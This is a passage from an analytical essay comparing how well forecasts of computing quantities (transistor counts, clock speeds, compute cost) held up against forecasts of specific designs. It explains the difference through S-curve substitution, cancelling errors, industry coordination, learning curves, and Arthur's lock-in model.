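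Eight of the 17 quantity forecasts pass that test, whereas two or three would pass by chance. Two of the 13 designs prevailed, about as many as would by chance if each had six rivals. The quantity forecasters therefore still did better, but this result depends on the assumed range. If even an uninformed person could have narrowed the quantity to one order of magnitude, the permitted error would be only 18 percent, and three forecasts would pass, about as many as by chance.

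A range of a factor of ten is more reasonable for five-year forecasts than for the longest ones, where it is too narrow: Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed by more than two orders of magnitude about roughly the same date. The number of rival designs also varies. In the early 1990s the main choice was between x86 and a handful of RISC instruction sets, and many experts still chose wrongly.

The comparison is also skewed because people forget the trends that broke. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They used each technology's whole history to decide, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The remaining 53 include some trends that changed direction, and the measured errors reflect this. But the only computing hardware among them was transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes,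 so they exclude clock speed, the most famous broken trend in computing. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warned of a strong sample bias.

The table above includes three forecasts of clock speed, a trend that ended. Of all the forecasts of quantities, 59 percent were within a factor of three. Forgetting the clock speed forecasts would raise this to 71 percent. Trends that end are therefore a real weakness in the case for quantities, but they do not reverse the result.

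A scorer can also choose a favourable measure after the event. Moravec's forecast is almost exactly right for GPUs at their peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, but 45 times too high for ordinary processors. Burger's total was also about right for GPUs but not for ordinary processors. Scoring both forecasts on ordinary processors reduces the number of quantity forecasts within a factor of three of the actual value from ten to eight.

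The choice of measures is now even wider in AI. Epoch AI puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, but the cost of getting a fixed result from a trained model has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini model had to produce about 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to answer 27 percent of the questions correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost generally falls five- to tenfold each year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

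Over five years, growth of 49 percent a year gives a factor of seven, while a fivefold yearly fall in cost gives a factor of about 3,000. Someone who forecasts only that "AI computing" will become a thousand times cheaper in five years could later claim success on one measure despite failing badly on the other. Judging each forecast in the unit the forecaster named avoids this problem. Most of the quantities in the table are transistors, gigahertz or speed on Linpack, which leave little room for argument. There is more room for argument about designs, because a GPU has thousands of cores by NVIDIA's count and far fewer by a stricter definition.

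The last objection is that architecture forecasts are often advocacy. The researchers who proposed the seven designs of 1997 and the superconducting supercomputer were arguing for their own inventions. Their success rate partly reflects how many inventions compete for each market, since at most a few can win. But people without a design of their own did badly too. Tanenbaum had no stake in SPARC, and the market-research firm IDC, which didn't make processors, overestimated Itanium's sales by a factor of 20 or more. Forecasters of quantities also had a stake in their predictions. Intel had good reason to promise 10 and 20 GHz processors, and chipmakers worked to make the industry's roadmaps come true.

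### Stricter and looser rules

The grading rule can affect the score as much as the forecasts do. The futurist Andy Hines regraded Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts and found that 49 percent had clearly come true by 2000. Another 25 percent were close, so a more generous grader could have reported 74 percent. Mullins passed 12 of 32 forecasts from the same book, or 38 percent, using the 30 percent rule on dates. Kott and Perconti scored their military forecasts at 76 percent by averaging the grades, 81 percent by counting those at least half right, and 89 percent by counting those that had pointed to a promising line of research.

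A rule based on dates has the advantage of applying equally to quantities and designs, so a late design is judged the same way as a late transistor count. The table below applies three versions of the rule to Intel's 1989 forecast, which seemed to favour quantities, and to the 2008 exascale study, which seemed to favour the design.

| Forecast | What happened | Within 10% of the horizon | Within 30% | At any date |
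|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel: 50 million transistors by 2000 | about half a year late | yes | yes | yes |
| Intel: 250 MHz by 2000 | about three years early | no | yes | yes |
| Intel: four processors on a chip by 2000 | seven years late | no | no | yes |
| Exascale study: an exaflop around 2020 | two years late | no | yes | yes |
| Exascale study: identical simple cores throughout | machines mixed CPUs and GPUs | no | no | no |

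Intel's transistor forecast does better than its design forecast under both rules that set a deadline. It loses that lead only under a rule that accepts any date, which would reward almost any forecast of a plausible design. The 30 percent rule is also generous, since it counts as correct a clock speed forecast that was too low by a factor of six. Intel passed the forecast speed of 250 MHz in 1997, just inside the rule's limit.

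The exascale result depends more on how the forecasts are graded. Under the 30 percent rule, the group's date counts as a success and its complete design as a failure, which is the opposite of the impression Kogge and Dally's review gives. The design looks better when graded feature by feature, as they graded it, but the date also looks good under a looser rule. The design does better than the date only if the grader gives the design credit for being partly right and the date none for being two years out.

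Across the whole table, forecasts of quantities score better than forecasts of designs under most pairs of rules. Of the 17 quantities, 15 are within a factor of ten, ten are within a factor of three, and eight, or 47 percent, are within a factor of 1.6. Counting the designs that partly prevailed, and Intel's four processors despite their late arrival, raises the score for designs from two to five of 13, or 38 percent, which is still below 47 percent. Scoring Moravec and Burger on ordinary processors as well would lower the 47 percent to 35, so designs can draw level, but only under the strictest rules for quantities and the most lenient rules for designs.

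## Why the total is steadier than its parts

Several mechanisms could explain why forecasts of quantities did better than forecasts of designs under most scoring rules. Some would keep the total growing steadily, while others would make it hard to predict which design will win. They also lead to different predictions about when a trend should fail.

### When one design stalls, buyers move to another

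A new design often improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits, so its performance traces an S-shaped curve. If another design is ready by then, buyers can switch to it, and the best performance on the market keeps rising. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* advises forecasters to plot the curves of successive generations, draw a line, called an envelope, that touches each one, and extrapolate that line.

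For example, suppose the performance of each design follows

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-0.6(t - \tau)}}$$

where K is the design's limit and τ is the year in which it reaches half that limit. Design A has a limit of 10 and reaches half of it in year 5. Each later design has ten times the limit of the one before and comes ten years later.

| Year | Design A | Design B | Design C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
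| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 95 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |

In year 15, a forecaster who knows only that the best performance has risen tenfold in ten years correctly predicts 500 for year 25. Another forecaster, who bets on the leading design, B, and understands its limits perfectly, predicts 100. Few people would bet on design C, which is still 20 times slower than B. But the trend holds only because C arrives on time. If C came five years later, B would still be the best machine in year 25, and the trend forecast would be five times too high.

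Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found that the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips rose in six waves from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling about every 33 months, the same rate they found by fitting a plain exponential to the years from 1973 onwards. The six-wave curve fitted the data better than exponentials did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. However, the curve has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly values, so some of the waves may be noise.

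Burg and Ausubel link the waves to new techniques for making silicon chips, such as silicon gates and ultraviolet lithography. Moravec and Kurzweil expected a new kind of device, such as carbon nanotubes, to replace the chips of the 1990s, but better ways of making silicon chips were enough to keep computing power growing.

*Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) summarises two broader findings. Koh and Magee found that the storage, transport and processing of information had improved continuously, whichever devices dominated at the time. Magee and colleagues studied 28 technologies and concluded that steady exponential growth describes record performance well when the records come from many designs and factories. An experience curve may suit a single design made in one factory better.

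Kurzweil took the argument much further. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his "cascade of S-curves", in which every technology levels off but each successor rises more steeply. It also quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought in 1983 that the technical route to superhuman intelligence "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Substitution is a reason to expect continued growth, but not to expect each curve to be steeper than the last.

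The total speed of supercomputers kept rising because builders switched designs, first from single processors to thousands of them, and then to GPUs. But people whose programs had to run in sequence had no new design to switch to, so their programs sped up much more slowly than before.

### Errors that partly cancel

The parts of a computer tend to improve in jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used records of 1.74 million electronic components to track 29 specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They found that 78 percent of the periods of substantial progress lasted only one year. In three-year spans that began with a jump, 79 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in the first year. Their measure exaggerates the jumps a little because it tracks the best performance so far, which can't fall.

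If the jumps come in different years, their combined effect is smoother than any one of them, and errors in forecasting them partly cancel. Suppose a computer's speed depends on nine separate improvements, each of which should double it over ten years. The expected gain is 2⁹, or 512-fold. Suppose also that the forecast for each improvement is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the total grows with the square root of their number:

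$$1.5^{\sqrt{9}} = 1.5^3 \approx 3.4$$

If all nine errors point the same way, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁹, or about 38.

A named design has no such protection. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies the "Anna Karenina principle" to inventions: many things must go right for a project to succeed, and a single failure is enough to end it. The superconducting petaflop machine, for example, depended on processors that were far from ready. If a design depends on five independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance of success, its own chance is only 33 percent. By contrast, if one of the nine improvements in the example above fails completely, the total still rises 256-fold.

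Some forecasts contained errors that cancelled, such as those in clock speed and number of processors in Stevens's 2001 supercomputer forecast. These errors were related because designers work within a limited power budget, and a slower clock leaves power for more processors. This makes the total steadier than it would be if the errors were independent.

Shared causes can also make errors add up. The three errors in Cotra's price for compute all raised it, so the result was almost ten times too high. Supply voltage is another shared cause. When it stopped falling, clock speeds, the number of cores a chip could run at once and the efficiency of supercomputers all fell short of forecasts.

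Moore's revised forecast of 1975 was right about the new rate of growth, a doubling every two years, but wrong about the product behind it and about how soon growth would slow. According to Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), Moore expected growth to slow over the next five years because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would leave almost no wasted space on a chip for designers to recover. These memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth then slowed almost at once. The number of components was therefore lower than he had predicted. Annual doubling until 1980 would have raised the number 32-fold, while doubling every two years gives a factor of 5.7, so the forecast could have been up to 5.7 times too high.

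### Planning to a shared forecast

A new chip factory needs machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and all of them have to be ready at about the same time. If the companies all plan for the date in a forecast, their planning helps make the forecast come true.

Mollick argues that competition kept chipmakers on schedule. In the late 1970s, American companies tried to prepare for a later generation of memory chips while developing 64-kilobit ones, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Their costs fell as production grew, so latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983 Japan had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM. A company could lose its market by falling behind the usual pace, or by attempting so much that its chips were late. Before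 foreign competition, a delay at a few American firms would have delayed the whole generation.

This explanation doesn't cover the early years of Moore's law. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody "was planning their business around it" in 1975, and by then the original ten-year forecast had come true. The industry didn't closely identify its pace with the law until the 1980s.

Part of the law's apparent steadiness also comes from the choice of data. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he could find none close to the complexity that was technically possible. Chips from those years would have fallen below the line. His Intel co-founder, Robert Noyce, reused the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining the gap. Mollick adds that people kept revising the law as the industry changed, so a series of different forecasts came to look like one accurate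 forecast.

Despite the work that went into the 2001 roadmap, coordination didn't keep clock speeds on target. A shared schedule can help companies combine partial solutions, but none of them had one for leakage, which limited every company's transistors in the same way. Competition didn't force companies to meet the targets either, because customers wanted fast programs and cared about gigahertz only as a sign of speed. Intel's Core 2 was a better processor than the Pentium 4 it replaced, even though its clock was slower. A memory maker that fell behind on density couldn't compensate in a similar way.

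Planning around a design can fail too, as it did with IA-64, because a rival can still offer customers something else.

### Rules for shrinking, and the money to follow them

Dennard and colleagues predicted how a smaller transistor would behave before anyone had built a chip from it. Forecasting line widths therefore partly meant estimating when engineers would finish work they already knew how to do. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* calculates the smallest area a transistor could occupy in each manufacturing process. By that measure, the number of transistors that would fit in a given area doubled every 2.2 years over the five generations up to 2002.

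Each step also needed a more expensive factory, and chipmakers could pay for it only by selling far more transistors. In *Moore's Law at Forty* (2006), Gordon Moore divided the industry's revenue by its output and found that a dollar bought about ten million transistors on average. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) proposed treating Moore's law as a learning curve, to link technical progress to the industry's growth.

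If that is correct, the trend depends on sales. With the transistor figures from Lafond and colleagues (0.582 for the yearly growth of production and 0.849 for its effect on cost, both in logarithms), the price halved every 1.4 years. If production had grown only half as fast, the price would have halved every 2.8 years:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.849 \times 0.582} \approx 1.4 \qquad \frac{\ln 2}{0.849 \times 0.291} \approx 2.8$$

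Over ten years, the first rate gives a 140-fold fall in price and the second a 12-fold fall. But sales and cost both changed so regularly that the data can't show that sales caused the fall in cost. Sales may instead have grown because transistors became cheaper.

Intel's record fits this explanation. Unexpectedly high sales of the Pentium helped to pay for unexpectedly expensive factories, and the transistor forecast held.

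### Early luck and lock-in

Designs become hard to predict when each sale makes the next one more likely. The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which begins with an island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to choose one side, everyone else follows, but nobody can predict which side it will be. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

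In the model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, and the other half are of type S and prefer B. The order in which they arrive is random. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience, for example. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives numbers adapted from the 1989 paper, which amount to the following, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier buyers:

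| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To an R buyer | 10 + 0.1 $n_A$ | 8 + 0.1 $n_B$ |
| To an S buyer | 8 + 0.1 $n_A$ | 10 + 0.1 $n_B$ |

An S buyer gives up B when 8 + 0.1 $n_A$ is greater than 10 + 0.1 $n_B$, which happens when A is more than 20 buyers ahead. After that everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. One possible run goes like this:

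| Buyers so far | Chose A | Chose B | Value of A to an S buyer | Value of B to an S buyer | Next S buyer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 46 | 13.4 | 14.6 | B |
| 200 | 97 | 103 | 17.7 | 20.3 | B |
| 300 | 156 | 144 | 23.6 | 24.4 | B |
| 361 | 191 | 170 | 27.1 | 27.0 | A |

B is ahead after 200 buyers. When the contest ends, A has only 53 percent of the market, but by the thousandth buyer it has 83 percent.

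*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a gambler's winnings, which rise or fall by one with each toss of a coin until they reach an upper or lower limit. With the limits at 21 either way, and A ahead by d buyers, the standard result is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{21 + d}{42}$$

Each technology starts with an even chance of winning the market. A lead of ten buyers raises A's chance to 74 percent, even though that is a tiny part of the eventual market. Knowing every buyer's preferences does not help predict the winner, because the result depends on the order in which the buyers arrive.

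The total is much easier to forecast than the winner. After 10,000 buyers, the winner is worth about 990 to the average newcomer, give or take a few percent, whether it is A or B. A forecaster could predict that value well even with no better than a 50% chance of naming the winner.

This works only because the two technologies are equally good. In Arthur's other version, everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each person who has already bought it, and B at 4 plus 0.3 for each person who has already bought it, so every buyer chooses A. After 90 sales A is worth 19, although B would have been worth 31 if people had bought it instead. In such a market, the total depends on which design wins.

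As Puffert explains, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B could profit by preventing this mistake, selling B below cost at first and raising the price later. With Arthur's numbers, subsidising the first 20 buyers would cost 63 in total. Once B had 90 buyers, it would be worth 31, while A, with none, would still be worth 10, so the company could recover the subsidy from three customers.

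Puffert replies that people often can't tell in advance which technology will turn out better. Itanium supports this. Intel could afford to back the design for years and had good reason to expect it to win, but misjudged how well it would perform. If companies could reliably identify the better design, outside forecasters could rely on which designs those companies invested in.

Arthur's model only partly fits the history of x86. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* attributes the success of IBM-compatible PCs to an early lead, which came from corporate buyers who considered IBM a safe choice. An outsider could hardly have foreseen in 1978 that IBM would choose an Intel processor for its PC three years later. But by 1992 x86 was far ahead, and the model predicts that a leader at that stage will stay ahead. The experts who expected RISC to win were wrong because they underestimated lock-in,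 not because of random events. ARM could win in phones because they were a new market with no existing x86 programs, so x86 had no lead there.

### The hardware lottery

Lock-in can also tie a type of hardware to the research that uses it. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. Companies and universities built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but could not afford to keep improving the chips without a consumer market.

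GPUs changed this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Once neural networks had succeeded on GPUs, chipmakers began to design hardware for them, which made it more expensive to try anything else. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a different approach to computer vision that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

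*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Chips designed for them may hold back alternatives that would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) more optimistically points out that researchers can write methods for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available and so create a market for it. Hooker admits that the lottery is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different machines.

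She also explains why chipmakers kept to general-purpose processors for so long. Developing a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, which made economic sense only if its intended use would last more than three years. Suppose a specialised chip is three times as fast as an ordinary processor when it goes on sale. If ordinary processors improve by 52 percent a year, they catch up in 2.6 years, too soon for the chip to pay off. At 20 percent a year, they take six years. Steady growth in the speed of ordinary processors therefore made specialised chips hard to justify, and the slowdown of the mid-2000s made them more viable. A forecaster who saw the slowdown coming could have expected a wider range of designs without knowing which would succeed.

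### Uses that nobody planned for

Forecasting a design requires predicting what people will want computers to do. To rank the seven designs of 1997, researchers had to guess which programs people would run, and several guessed that most programs would still run as a single thread.

In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls people's behaviour the main difficulty in predicting technology. People often use inventions in ways their makers never intended, and old technologies often survive. Railways were expected to replace horses, but passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905. Similarly, every GPU still needs a CPU beside it to run ordinary software.

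The GPU's rise depended on video games, which created a mass market for parallel arithmetic in the 1990s, and on neural networks, which created a much larger market for the same chips after 2012. As Hooker notes, psychologists and computer scientists had argued in the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware. They were right about the kind of hardware, but they had no reason to look for it in game consoles and PCs.

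Totals also depend on demand. Moravec's forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy came true only on graphics cards. Without video games, someone might have built cheap parallel chips for another purpose, or Moravec might have been far off. His success is weaker evidence for relying on trends than it appears, because it depended on a market he had expected to be temporary.

### Which explanations warn of a break

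In 2001 a forecaster could have used these explanations to check the roadmap's target of 11.5 GHz for 2010. The clearest reason for doubt was physical, because the target depended on nearly ideal transistors and very low voltages. Dongarra and Walker recognised the danger that year.

Averaging was also a reason to doubt that clock speeds would keep rising. Past gains had only two main sources, faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages, and Kahng had said that the second was nearly exhausted. There was also no good substitute, since superconducting chips were not ready. Coordination was no reason for doubt, because the companies still agreed on the target. But a shared plan is only weak evidence that an industry can keep a trend going, even if it shows that the industry will try.

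The same checks would have been more encouraging for transistor counts, because chipmakers could still use finer lines, new materials and larger chips, and had the money to do so. These checks are much easier in hindsight.

Budgets can also set a limit that forecasters can see in advance. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year from the $400 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it would reach about $97 billion after five years. Forecasters should therefore separate growth in spending from growth in performance per dollar, because spending growth is likely to slow sooner. There is also a limit to how far chipmakers can shorten the numbers their chips use. They have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic for some AI work, and halving the length twice more would bring them to a single bit.

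Lock-in and unforeseen uses are little help in predicting when a total will stop growing, but they help a forecaster decide whether to predict a specific design. Before a market has settled, the leading design may owe its position to luck, so a forecaster should assign some probability to several designs. Once the market has settled, the leader will probably stay ahead, but only in that market and only while switching remains expensive. A strict physical limit can also make a design easier to predict by ruling out the alternatives, as the energy budget did for the exascale group in 2008.

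If none of these conditions applies, a trend is the better choice, as long as several designs could supply the quantity being forecast. Clock speed and Itanium sales were numbers, but each depended on one way of building computers, so forecasting them carried much of the risk of forecasting a named design. More detail about current products may not improve a forecast. When M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 component specifications, adding 20 measures of the products on sale and the companies making them did not improve on forecasts from the past record alone.
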